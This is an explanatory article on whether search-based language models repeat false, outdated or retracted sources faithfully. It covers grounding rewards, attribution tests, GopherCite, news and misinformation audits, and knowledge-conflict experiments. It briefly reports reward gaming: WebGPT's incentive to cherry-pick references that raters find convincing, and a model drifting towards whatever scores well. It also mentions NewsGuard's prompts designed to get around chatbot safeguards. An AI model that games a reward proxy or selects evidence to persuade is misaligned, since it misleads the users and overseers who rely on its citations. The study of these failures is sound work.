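# Rewarding language models for faithfulness to sources that are wrong, outdated or contradictory

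## How does faithfulness to a source differ from truth?

A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Many models now search the web before answering and cite what they find. People easily confuse the faithfulness of a cited answer with its truthfulness. *Faithfulness* is agreement with the sources, whether or not they are right, while *truthfulness* is agreement with the facts. A faithful answer is also true if every source is right, but web pages contain errors, go out of date and contradict each other. A system that accurately reports a wrong page repeats the mistake with a citation attached.

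### From query to cited claim

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work of a search-based model to three actions: search, fetch and stop. A search sends a query to a search engine, which returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, address and short extract. A fetch retrieves the text of one page. The model alternates between the two, choosing each step based on what it has read, until it stops and writes an answer that cites some of the pages.

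A *research agent* is a language model that runs many searches, reads pages and writes a report with citations. Most of these agents now follow a similar loop, which *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) summarizes as plan, retrieve, read, update and synthesize. Some products divide this work among several agents. In the research feature of Anthropic's model Claude, a lead agent assigns searches to sub-agents and another sub-agent handles the citations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*.

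A model can answer from the pages it reads or from *stored knowledge*, which papers call parametric knowledge. Stored knowledge is what the model can state from its training without consulting a page, and it remains available while the model reads. Yu and colleagues list a typical failure in which the report needs information that the pages lack and the agent fills the gap from stored knowledge. The resulting sentence can look exactly like one taken from a source.

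To check an answer, developers split it into claims. A *claim* is a single statement that can be checked on its own, so "the firm opened in 1998 and employs 300 people" contains two. A page *supports* a claim when a reader would conclude that the claim holds according to the page. A *verifier* is a model or program that decides whether a page supports a claim. *Averaging Bias* (2026) prints the full instructions for a verifier that receives a source document and one sentence from a summary of it. The verifier returns 1 if the document directly supports or trivially implies every factual claim in the sentence, and 0 otherwise or if in doubt. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) uses a model that estimates the probability that the cited source entails the claim, and counts 0.5 or higher as support. Both verifiers compare the claim only with the source.

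Verdicts like these can serve as a training signal through reinforcement learning. The model attempts the same task several times, and its attempts differ because it chooses words partly by chance. A scoring procedure gives each attempt a number, called the reward. The training algorithm then makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less probable. One widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares the attempts within a group, as *ToE* (2026) explains. If four attempts score 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, the average is 0.6, and the model shifts towards the attempt that scored 0.9 and away from the one that scored 0.3. Over many questions, the model becomes more likely to do whatever scores well, which may not be what its developers intended.

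A *grounding reward* is a training score that rises when a verifier finds a system's claims supported by its sources. The formulas vary, but each is limited by the information available to the verifier.

### Four combinations

A well-known myth holds that people use only a tenth of their brains. Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DREAM*, a framework for evaluating research agents, pair the myth with its correction and find a web page to match each. A Britannica page supports the claim that humans use virtually all of the brain throughout the day, even in sleep. A page on the site Gaia supports the claim that most humans use only 10% of it. Suppose a user asks a search-based model how much of the brain people use. Its answer can go four ways:

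| | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | Cites Britannica, writes "virtually all" | Cites Gaia, writes "10%" |
| **Unfaithful** | Cites Gaia, writes "virtually all" | Cites Britannica, writes "10%" |

A verifier that compares each answer with its cited page passes the upper row and fails the lower one. It does not separate the columns, so the myth and the correction both get full marks when each matches its cited page. In the lower row, a model that ignored Gaia and gave the right figure from stored knowledge gets the same failing mark as one that misreported Britannica. The first model deserves to fail in one sense, because a user who follows the link will find the opposite of what it wrote, but the user still gets the right figure.

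Some verifiers divide the lower row further. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) separates claims that the retrieved passages refute from "ungrounded" claims, which the passages don't support but which may well be true. This distinction doesn't divide the upper row.

Ben Avraham and colleagues tested for this failure. They built 15 pairs of claims like the one about the brain, each claim with a page that supports it, and gave batches of 15 claims to two scoring systems, raising the share of false claims from none to all. The citation score from DeepResearch Bench, an earlier benchmark for research agents, stayed at about 100% throughout. Their own factuality score, which ignores the citations and relies on a new web search, fell almost as fast as the share of false claims rose.

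The flat line was inevitable because the researchers chose false pages that matched the false claims. The experiment therefore shows what a page check misses, but not how often false pages turn up in practice. The factuality score compares a claim with other pages rather than measuring truth directly, so it would presumably be wrong where most of those pages repeat the same myth. Some of the pairs are also less clear-cut than the one about the brain. For example, one "false" claim is only that widespread adoption of electric cars *may* increase emissions.

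Papers do not distinguish faithfulness from truth consistently, and a metric's name can be misleading. *Nomad* (2026) reports a "factuality" score that measures whether the cited sources support a report's claims, which is faithfulness. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) offers a detailed labelling scheme but assumes that the source document and world knowledge do not contradict each other, so the scheme does not cover answers that are faithful but false. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) comes closer to the table above. It tests models on written briefs about places and judges separately where each claim came from and whether it is correct. For claims drawn from the brief, however, "correct" means that the model read the brief properly, so a claim that copies an error in the brief would count as correct. *CompareDR* (2026) separates faithfulness from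 truth by having its judge give two verdicts on every claim, one on the citation, using only the report's own sources, and one on the fact, for which the judge may use all the available evidence.

Data from deployed systems also suggest that reading sources accurately and choosing good ones are separate skills. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) scored 761,495 citations from ten search-based models. Of these, 30.6% distorted the source, and 27.1% relied on a type of source unsuited to the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question. Claude Haiku distorted its sources least often (12.3%) but used unsuitable ones 30.1% of the time. For GPT-5 the figures were 42.3% and 8.0%. The study judged suitability by the kind of publication and the subject area, not by whether a particular page was right, and a blog may be right where an official page is out of date.

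### "According to" the source

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google, 2021) gives a careful definition of faithfulness. Under this definition, a statement *s*, made at a time *t*, is attributable to identified sources if the system supplies parts *P* of a body of text along with *s*, and a generic hearer is willing to affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*".

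Their example is the claim that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source paragraph gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release date, November 1968, but not his age, so the hearer has to do the subtraction. Attribution therefore allows for some inference. The full definition also covers sentences that depend on what came before, such as "He was 25 years old". The hearer first expands such a sentence into a statement that can be checked on its own, and a sentence that can't be expanded in this way fails. The definition includes a time *t* because the meaning of sentences such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" depends on when someone says them. Including *t* doesn't require the source to be up to date.

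Rashkin and colleagues applied the test strictly in their trials with human annotators. Annotators first decided whether they could understand the output without the source, because readers who can see the source tend to fill in what a vague sentence leaves out without noticing. Then they saw the source and judged whether it supported all of the information in the output. An output failed if it left out important context or changed a small detail.

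Rashkin and colleagues avoid absolute judgments about factuality. They treat the source as a given reference and leave its quality to other measures, which would have to run alongside theirs. Their test establishes only an *attributed claim*, a claim about what a source says. For example, "According to the Gaia page, most people use 10% of their brains" is a true attributed claim. But the user usually reads the plain assertion that most people use 10% of their brains, followed by a link. To get from the attributed claim to the plain one, we also have to assume that the page is right.

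### GopherCite and the Red Bull problem

Developers encountered the difference between support and truth early on. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) documents the problem unusually well, although the system it describes, DeepMind's GopherCite, is now mainly of historical interest.

GopherCite sent the user's question to Google Search, read the results and produced a short answer with a quotation from one page. Software forced the quotation to match the page word for word. Paid raters compared pairs of answers and judged whether each was *plausible*, meaning a reasonable, on-topic reply, and *supported*, meaning that the quotation was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. The instructions told raters to withhold "supported" from any answer they happened to know was false. The team trained a second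 network, the reward model, on 33,242 rated pairs to predict which answer raters would prefer and whether they would find it both supported and plausible. It then used reinforcement learning to train GopherCite to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. The reward model received only the quotation, not the page around it, so it could not detect when a quotation was out of context.

GopherCite did well by its own standard. In its best configurations, raters found 80% of its answers both plausible and supported on a set of factual questions, and 67% on a set that called for explanations. The team also tested it on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tend to draw out popular misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of those answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. The original Gopher model, which gave no evidence, scored 21.2% on that second measure.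 Gopher scored higher on truthfulness alone, at 31.0% against GopherCite's 22.4%, although it also gave uninformative answers more often. The version of GopherCite in this test had not been trained with reinforcement learning, but the reward model picked the best of 16 drafts, so the answers still reflect what the reward favoured.

When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page that gave the drink's slogan as "it gives you wings". When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them", with a quotation about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters marked both answers as plausible and supported.

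These aren't quite examples of a false source, however. The Red Bull page is accurate, because "Red Bull gives you wings" is the company's slogan. A strict annotator using the test from Rashkin and colleagues would probably not agree that, according to the page, drinking Red Bull gives you wings. The raters were lenient about what counted as support, and Menick and colleagues acknowledge that their training data for raters did not cover such cases. The Gaia page on the brain provides a clearer example of a faithful but false answer, because even the strictest reading of the page supports the myth.

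Menick and colleagues point to a deeper problem with requiring quotes, which is that some true answers have no source to quote. TruthfulQA also includes a question about how much of the brain people use, and GopherCite answered it correctly ("all of it") by quoting an article that debunks the myth. But hardly anyone writes a page to explain that Red Bull does not cause wings to grow, so a system that must quote something cannot support the true answer. Requiring support therefore favours claims that people bother to write down, even when no page contains an error.

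Menick and colleagues also acknowledge in their abstract that "not all claims supported by evidence are true". GopherCite treated whatever Google returned as reliable, but they doubt that a list of approved sites would solve this, since even Wikipedia contains errors and no list would cover every claim of interest.

### Why developers check the page anyway

*WebGPT* (2021), which describes an early web-browsing model from OpenAI, explains why support is worth rewarding even though it is an imperfect stand-in for truth. Judging whether a claim is true can be very hard, because the claim may be technical, subjective or vague, and judging how well sources support it is much easier. It is also easier to write unambiguous instructions for judging support, so raters agree more often and the training data contain less noise. Users can also follow the references and judge for themselves.

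More recent work has measured how hard it is to check whether claims are true. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from research agents' reports in the specialists' own fields, including some hidden claims with known answers. The specialists got 60.8% of the hidden claims right, whereas someone who rejected them all would have scored about 84%. The researchers had planted errors in 120 of the 143 hidden claims, so the specialists' score mainly shows how easily an expert overlooks a subtle mistake in a long report. When the specialists instead reviewed verdicts and evidence from AI fact-checkers, they reached 90.9% after three rounds. Huang and colleagues note that a single claim can take hours to verify and that a report may contain hundreds. Their benchmark of 944 claims took over 400 hours of expert time.

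Automated fact-checking is cheaper, but training needs a great deal of it. The best checker in *DeepFact* searches the literature for each claim. Running on GPT-4.1, it was right 83.4% of the time and cost $1.16 per claim. A modest training run with 1,000 questions, eight attempts at each and 100 claims per attempt would produce 800,000 claims, which would cost about $930,000 to check. Checking claims in groups of ten lowers the cost to $0.21 per claim, or $168,000 in total, but accuracy falls to 76.3%.

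A page verifier only has to check one claim against one page, and it can be quite reliable at this narrower job. In *Chaining the Evidence* (2026), which trains search agents with a reward based partly on citations, the judge model agreed with human reviewers on 95.1% of 164 citation checks. The sample was small and the task was easier than fact-checking, so this figure isn't directly comparable to a fact-checker's accuracy. The cost argument for page checks is also weaker than it used to be, since the *DeepFact* checker's accuracy rose to 87.2% with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.1. Still, a developer who needs hundreds of thousands of verdicts has an obvious reason to prefer the page check.

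Checking a claim against a page takes less work partly because raters don't have to judge whether the page is right, and developers have known this from the start. *WebGPT* acknowledges that its procedure gives the model an incentive to cherry-pick references that raters will find convincing, even if they don't fairly reflect the evidence. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, still found no benchmark that audits the whole chain from the claim through the citation and the passage to the reliability of the source.

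## How often do search-based systems pass on false or outdated pages?

A search-based model can misreport an accurate page or faithfully repeat a false or outdated one. Checking the answer against the page catches only the first error. Most audits of deployed products count both errors together, along with missing links and lack of context, so their headline rates are a poor measure of how often systems faithfully repeat bad pages. A few audits and experiments come closer to measuring this separately.

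### How a page can be bad

Pages mislead for at least five reasons, which differ in how much evidence of the fault a system could find.

Unless the publisher adds a correction, a page with an honest error usually looks like an accurate one. A system can then catch the error only by comparing the page with other pages or with stored knowledge.

People who publish deliberate falsehoods also try to make the page look credible. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media spread it with a video that impersonated the French magazine *Le Point*, so a page carrying the video would appear to rest on a reputable source. A system could catch the falsehood only by noticing that the magazine never ran the story, finding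 a fact-check or recognising the site as a propaganda outlet. Researchers and governments keep lists of state-controlled and state-aligned sites, and NPR used these lists to classify links.

Satire is often obvious from its setting, but the clues can disappear when another site republishes the text. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, gives an example in which the source's title offered a clue. When Radio France asked Google's assistant Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini cited a comic radio segment called "Charline Explodes the Facts".

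An outdated page was accurate when it was published. In the same study, Microsoft's Copilot generated an answer for the BBC that described a bird flu vaccine trial in Oxford as under way, but its source was a BBC article from 2006. The date on a page shows how old it is, but a system needs a newer page to tell whether the facts have changed.

Retracted studies, which journals have formally withdrawn, provide the clearest evidence. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* describes a breast cancer paper that its journal retracted in May 2025 and that both the publisher and the medical index PubMed clearly marked as retracted. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) reports that OpenAlex, an open index of research, held 397 of 400 retracted papers and flagged 392 as retracted. But a copy saved before the retraction carries no notice,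 and the librarian Tay, in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, calls PDFs that users upload a blind spot. A retraction also doesn't prove that every finding in the paper is false.

### From a joke to an answer

The best-known case of a search-based system repeating a bad page involves Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. Soon after their general release in May 2024, one advised people to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza.

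The advice had started as a joke on a discussion forum. MediaPost's *Google Blames 'Data Voids' For Nonsensical Search Results* reports that some of the strange answers that month came from spoof comments about a decade old. Google explained in *AI Overviews* that forums often contain authentic first-hand information but also sarcastic and trolling posts. The forum post was relevant to the query because it addressed sliding cheese, and the summary repeated its suggestion without the humour.

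The advice to eat rocks came from a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website. Hardly anyone writes seriously about eating rocks, and Google calls such a gap in good material a "data void". Google said the Overview "faithfully linked to one of the only websites that tackled the question". A verifier comparing the answer with that page would presumably have passed it. A cruder check on the type of source might have passed it too, since the company looks like a reasonable authority on rocks.

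Google appears to have responded at first by showing fewer Overviews. The marketing company BrightEdge estimated that the share of search results with Overviews fell from 84% to 15%, although Google disputed the data (Fortune, 2024). The glue answer still sometimes appeared in June 2024 when people asked how much glue to put on a pizza.

AI Overviews have since become more accurate. The New York Times and the AI startup Oumi tested them on a standard set of factual questions, and they answered 85% correctly in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, according to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews*. But The Decoder reports that the linked pages failed to fully support 37% of the correct answers in the earlier test and 56% in the later one, after Google had moved to its Gemini 3 model. A check that required full support from the linked pages would therefore have rejected more than half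 of the correct answers in the later test. Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most cited sites, so user posts remain a common source. Neither the accuracy rate nor the support rate measures how often a wrong answer matched a wrong page.

### What the news audits count

In the EBU study, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 common questions in May and June 2025. They rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing problems affected 31% of answers, accuracy problems 20% and missing context 14%.

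The 31% figure mostly measures unfaithfulness, because the journalists judged whether the cited source supported the claims. Gemini raised it considerably. About 72% of its answers had significant sourcing problems, compared with 15% to 24% for the other assistants, and 42% of its answers didn't link to any specific page.

The accuracy figure is more relevant to bad pages, but it combines errors with several causes. Gemini wrote that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to "fentanyl-related items". The White House page it cited explains that the tariffs were a punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking, so Gemini misreported a good source. Copilot's claim about the Oxford vaccine trial repeated an old article. Copilot also named Francis as the current pope in an answer that gave the date of his death, which looks more like a failure of reasoning. The EBU report confirms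 that some errors came from misreading current sources and others from outdated sources, but it doesn't count each type, so the 20% is at best a rough ceiling on serious factual errors due to bad pages.

The ceiling could also be too low for ordinary use, because each question came with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which steered the assistant towards professional journalism and away from propaganda and content farms. The broadcasters also have a stake in the results, since they compete with AI assistants for audiences. Their own comparison still shows some progress. On BBC questions alone, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in the 2025 round.

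A more recent audit, described in Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), sorted errors by cause. Over two weeks in February 2026, researchers wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from each day's reporting by six regional BBC services and put them to six commercial chatbots. Of the 12,600 answers, 1,497 were wrong, and three language models classified the reasons. In 38.8% of the errors, the chatbot had failed to find relevant material. In another 32.7%, it had answered from a page on the same topic with different facts. When a chatbot found a correct source, it almost always extracted the right answer.

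This suggests that current models rarely misread a simple fact on a good page. The EBU study found far more misreporting, but it used older, free products and examined whole written answers. A model has many more chances to distort a source in a written answer than in a multiple-choice question.

About 4% of the 12,600 answers in the Stanford sample were errors that came from a substitute page (32.7% of the 1,497 errors). This is one of the better available estimates of how often a chatbot faithfully reports the wrong page, but the substitute pages weren't necessarily false. For example, BBC Hindi had reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. A chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12% and answered 10%. The audit counted this as an error because it treated the BBC article as correct, but an outsider can't tell from the figures alone which page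 is right. The estimate also covers only routine news, because the researchers didn't look for topics on which false pages circulate.

### Audits of planted falsehoods

NewsGuard, a company that tracks online misinformation, tests how chatbots respond when false pages are known to exist. It also sells reliability ratings for news sites, so it has a commercial interest in showing that chatbots choose their sources badly.

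NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier (*AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, 2025). For each audit, NewsGuard picks ten false claims that are spreading online. It turns each claim into three prompts: a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious prompt designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards (Euronews, 2025). NewsGuard blamed the increase on web search, saying that chatbots that once declined to answer questions about recent news now searched for an answer and treated unreliable sites as credible.

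Part of that increase comes from the chatbots answering more often. In August 2024 they gave no answer to 31% of the prompts, so they couldn't repeat a falsehood in those cases. The last column below leaves out unanswered prompts. The row for July 2025 comes from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), which covered 11 chatbots.

| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | False share of answers given |
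|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 26% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 35% |

Among prompts that the chatbots did answer, the rate rose from 26% to 35% over the year, well short of doubling, and it was lower in July 2025 than in August 2024. A 14-point jump in a single month probably has more to do with which ten claims were chosen than with any change in the products. Results for single chatbots are even less reliable. The Decoder lists Claude at 10% and Gemini at about 17% for August 2025, or three and five bad answers out of 30. In NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), the 11 chatbots tested in January 2026 repeated false claims more than 28% of the time.

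These rates are more relevant to the problem of bad pages than the EBU's 45%, because the false claims were circulating online. But they don't show that a chatbot read a false page and reported it accurately. It might have accepted the premise of a leading question without any support from a page. A malicious prompt tests whether a chatbot will write falsehoods on request, which has little to do with reading sources.

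In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots with internet access on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran, or by groups aligned with them. They asked each chatbot one neutral and one leading question about each story, and used no malicious prompts. NPR graded the answers against NewsGuard's fact-checks. To count as a debunk, an answer had to challenge the falsehood at the start, analyse it accurately somewhere in the text and reach the right conclusion. About three-quarters of the answers met all three conditions. The remaining quarter includes "muddled" answers that met only some of them.

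The test also included ordinary search results, which makes it possible to separate the model's performance from the web's. NPR counted a page of search results as a failure when every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. By a comparable standard, chatbots failed less often than search results, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google's Overviews debunked most of the false stories, while Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of them, though Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many "failed" answers still contained useful context and links.

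Some of NPR's evidence links bad answers to bad pages. State-aligned sites appeared more often among the sources for Claude's failed answers than for its successful ones. This is a correlation, and a shortage of good coverage of the story could explain both the failures and the use of those sites. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools give more inaccurate answers when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

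Such answers can be hard to classify, as Meta AI's response to the story about Ukrainian soldiers shows. It attributed the claim to *Le Point*, as the fake video did. It also included a note that no official confirmation had been found, but only in the sixth paragraph, so a reader who stopped earlier would have come away with the false claim.

### Outdated passages

An experiment can isolate the effect of a bad page by adding one and leaving everything else the same. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues did this with outdated text in *HoH* (2025). They compared monthly snapshots of Wikipedia from June to November 2024, found sentences in which a fact had changed, and had language models write a question for each change. Each question had a current answer and at least one outdated answer, each with a supporting passage. The full set contains 96,124 questions, and they ran their tests on 10,000 of them.

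Ouyang and colleagues first checked how often a search would return outdated text. A standard keyword search engine placed an outdated article in the top five results for 88% of questions, and a current one for 87%. Because the old and new versions of an article are almost identical, keyword matching can't separate them. When the researchers made the engine favour recent pages, the share of questions with an outdated article in the top five fell to 50%, but the share with a current one also fell, to 70%.

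In the next experiment, three open models received passages directly. In one condition, each model saw one current passage and two irrelevant ones on a similar topic. The other condition added one outdated passage. The models could decline to answer, and these refusals make up the remainder in each condition.

| Model | Correct, without outdated passage | Correct, with it | Wrong, without outdated passage | Wrong, with it |
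|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 81% | 4% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 69% | 5% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 54% | 4% | 20% |

In *HoH*, a single outdated passage at least tripled every model's rate of wrong answers. Adding more irrelevant passages had little effect, so the extra errors probably come from models accurately reporting the outdated passage. *HoH* is therefore the most direct measurement of this fault, which checking an answer against its source page would miss.

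The models had the evidence they needed to avoid the mistake. Their instructions included the current date, each passage carried the date of its last change, and the researchers told the models to prioritise the most recent information. The order of the passages still made a large difference. The largest model answered 9% of questions wrongly when the newest passage came first and 20% when the oldest did. The smallest model did better with the oldest first, so no single ordering fixes the problem.

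The exact rates shouldn't be applied to current products because these models date from 2024 and are much weaker than today's best. The outdated passages also came from earlier versions of the same Wikipedia article, whereas old pages on the real web come from many sources and often differ more visibly from new ones. The researchers acknowledge this limitation.

### Retracted studies

Retractions have become much more common. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) counts 13,210 papers with a first retraction notice dated 2023, more than in any earlier year. Human researchers often miss the notices, too. In the OpenAlex sample described above, 53% of the retracted papers were cited by at least one work published a year or more after the retraction.

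Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free AI tools between June and September 2025 in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*. They chose 15 retracted papers, the ten most cited and the five most recently retracted at the time. They gave every tool only each paper's keywords and asked for an overview of the topic and a list of relevant articles. Copilot included a retracted paper without a warning for 2 of the 15 topics, ChatGPT 5 for 3, and SciSpace, a tool marketed for scientific work, for 8. The study counted a tool as correct if it never mentioned the retracted paper, so the error rate among retracted papers that a tool did mention must be at least as high.

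They then asked for a summary of the paper, whether a journal had retracted it and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, getting every question right for 8 of the 15 papers. None of the three tools designed for research did so for any paper. The marking was strict, since a description such as "heavily criticized" counted as wrong if the tool didn't mention the retraction.

Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, measured how often models warn users when they rely on a retracted paper. They took 93 retracted papers on stem cells and asked the models which study had reached each paper's conclusion. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers and disclosed the retraction in 47. Grok 3 based 69 answers on retracted papers and gave a warning in 32. DeepSeek mostly invented references, so its results are not very informative about how it treats real ones. The questions practically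 forced the models towards retracted work, and some answers may have come from stored knowledge rather than a search, so the study is informative about warnings but not about how often ordinary users encounter the problem.

A model's stored knowledge seems to be a poor safeguard against retracted research. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed papers, all retracted well before the models' training data ended. Without web access, the models identified only 12% to 18% of the papers as retracted. One possible reason is that training data often contain a paper without any mention of its retraction. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* found that about a third of the retracted papers it searched for were in peS2o, a large collection of scientific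 text. For 79% of a checked sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

When the models in Thelwall's test wrongly cleared a paper, their output often stated that the supplied text contained no sign of a retraction. They did much better when the text was labelled. A comparison set of about 34,000 articles included three retracted papers with "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and the models identified the retraction in eight of nine attempts when given the full texts. A search-based system that fetches the publisher's current page would also receive this label, but one that fetches an old copy would probably have to rely on the model's training.

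## What do models do when a page contradicts what they know?

A bad page does less harm if the model already has the right answer and sticks to it. A *memory conflict* is a disagreement between a page and the model's stored knowledge. Researchers study these conflicts by showing models false text. Models usually follow the page when the text is coherent and the claim is believable. They tend to resist absurd claims more, though not reliably. Models from 2026 still behave much the same way.

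### The standard experiment

Most studies follow the same four steps:

1. Ask the model a question without any page and record its answer. Careful studies repeat the question to make sure that the answer is stable.
2. Prepare a *counterfactual page*, a text that the experimenters have altered or written to state something false.
3. Ask the same question again with the page attached.
4. Check whether the new answer matches the page, the recorded answer or neither.

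The *adoption rate* is the share of new answers that match the page, and the *retention rate* is the share that match the model's own earlier answer. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, follows the page on 50, keeps its own answer on 20 and says something else on 30. Its adoption rate is 50% and its retention rate is 20%.

Many papers combine the two in a single number, the memorization ratio, which comes from Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*:

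$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers that match the original answer and $p_s$ is the share that match the substitute on the page. In the example, the ratio is 20 / (20 + 50), or 29%. The formula leaves out the 30 answers that matched neither, so it can hide that models often give a third, usually wrong, answer when a page conflicts with what they know.

The choice of questions also matters. If researchers keep only those the model first answered correctly, then whenever the model adopts the page's answer, it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. If they keep all the questions, some contradicting pages will be correct, and the model will be right to follow them.

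### Swapped names and coherent passages

Longpre and colleagues used software to find questions whose answer was a person, date, number, organisation or place. The software then replaced every mention of the answer in the question's accompanying passage with another of the same kind. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. The model still answered Germany when asked whom the US fought in the First World War.

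The tests mostly used T5, an early Google language model, after training it to answer questions from retrieved passages. In most tests, the version trained on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, gave the substituted answer at most half the time. It gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and a version trained on news questions did so in up to 75%. Larger models were more likely to keep the original answer. On questions similar to those in training, the memorization ratio rose from below 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

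Longpre and colleagues saw this as a fault because they wanted a model that would read its passage and keep up with changing facts. But they noted that there is good reason for a model not to rely on a nonsensical passage. When they replaced a number or date with a name, the memorization ratio reached at least 83% on familiar questions.

Their step 1 differs from the later standard in that they recorded the model's answer with the original passage attached. On unfamiliar questions, the model may have read the answer from the passage and had none stored in memory, which may be why the ratio was much lower on those questions.

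Two years later, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* that models had seemed stubborn because the altered text made so little sense. In their example, swapping one name produced a sentence saying that London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. ChatGPT answered Washington D.C., as most people would, because the rest of the sentence describes that city.

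The researchers therefore had ChatGPT write a whole new passage in support of the contrary answer. One passage named Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France, placed the royal palace there and cited the French government's website. A separate model checked that each passage supported its answer. The researchers also dropped any question on which a model changed its answer after reading its own account of the facts, since the change suggested a weak belief.

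ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 mostly kept their own answers when names were swapped, but nearly always followed the text when given coherent passages. When every passage supported the contrary answer, the memorization ratio on questions about people, places and works was 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4 and 15.8% for PaLM 2. Because the same models took both tests, the difference must come from the text, not from improvements since T5. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, a 2026 paper that tries to reconcile earlier findings, also attributes the gap between the two studies to the quality of the evidence. The ratios rose sharply when Xie and colleagues added a passage that agreed with the model, so that the passages contradicted each other.

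Xie and colleagues measured how receptive models are to a page, whether or not it is right, so these low ratios don't show how often a false page displaces a right answer. GPT-4 answered only 50.8% of these questions correctly without help, so the contrary passage was sometimes the true one. For example, one model's stored answer for the producer of the film *The Cardinal* was Martin Ransohoff, and the passage written to contradict it correctly named Otto Preminger.

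### ClashEval: when the page is wrong and when the model is

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) separated the two cases. Its benchmark has over 1,200 questions, each with a document that contains the answer. The questions cover six domains: drug dosages from UpToDate, a reference site for clinicians; news from the Associated Press; and Olympic records, dates, names and places from Wikipedia.

They then altered each document by varying amounts. They multiplied numbers in the dosage, news and sports documents by ten factors from 0.1 to 10, and moved years by up to a century in either direction. They gave names and places a slight, a significant and a comical change, so "Bob Green" might become "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

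One question asks for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation in adults with psychiatric disorders. According to the unaltered document, it is 30 mg. GPT-4o answered as follows:

| Dose on the page | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| No page | 20 mg |
| 3 mg (0.1 times the original) | 20 mg |
| 12 mg (0.4 times) | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (unaltered) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg (1.5 times) | 45 mg |
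| 300 mg (10 times) | 20 mg |

The correct page fixed the model's mistake. The page with the tenfold error had no effect, presumably because 300 mg is so far from any dose in the model's stored knowledge. But the model accepted 45 mg, which is a plausible dose but wrong by enough to matter to a patient. A verifier comparing answers with pages would pass the 45 mg answer and fail all three of the 20 mg answers given with altered pages. Those 20 mg answers were also wrong, so a model can reject a false page and still answer incorrectly.

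The main results leave out cases like these altered olanzapine pages, in which both the page and the model's own answer are wrong. The first three columns of figures below cover cases in which the model's own answer was right and the page was wrong. The last column covers the opposite case.

| Model | Kept its right answer | Adopted the false page | Gave neither | Adopted a correct page when its own answer was wrong |
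|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 59% | 31% | 10% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 44% | 40% | 16% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | 49% | 12% | 86% |
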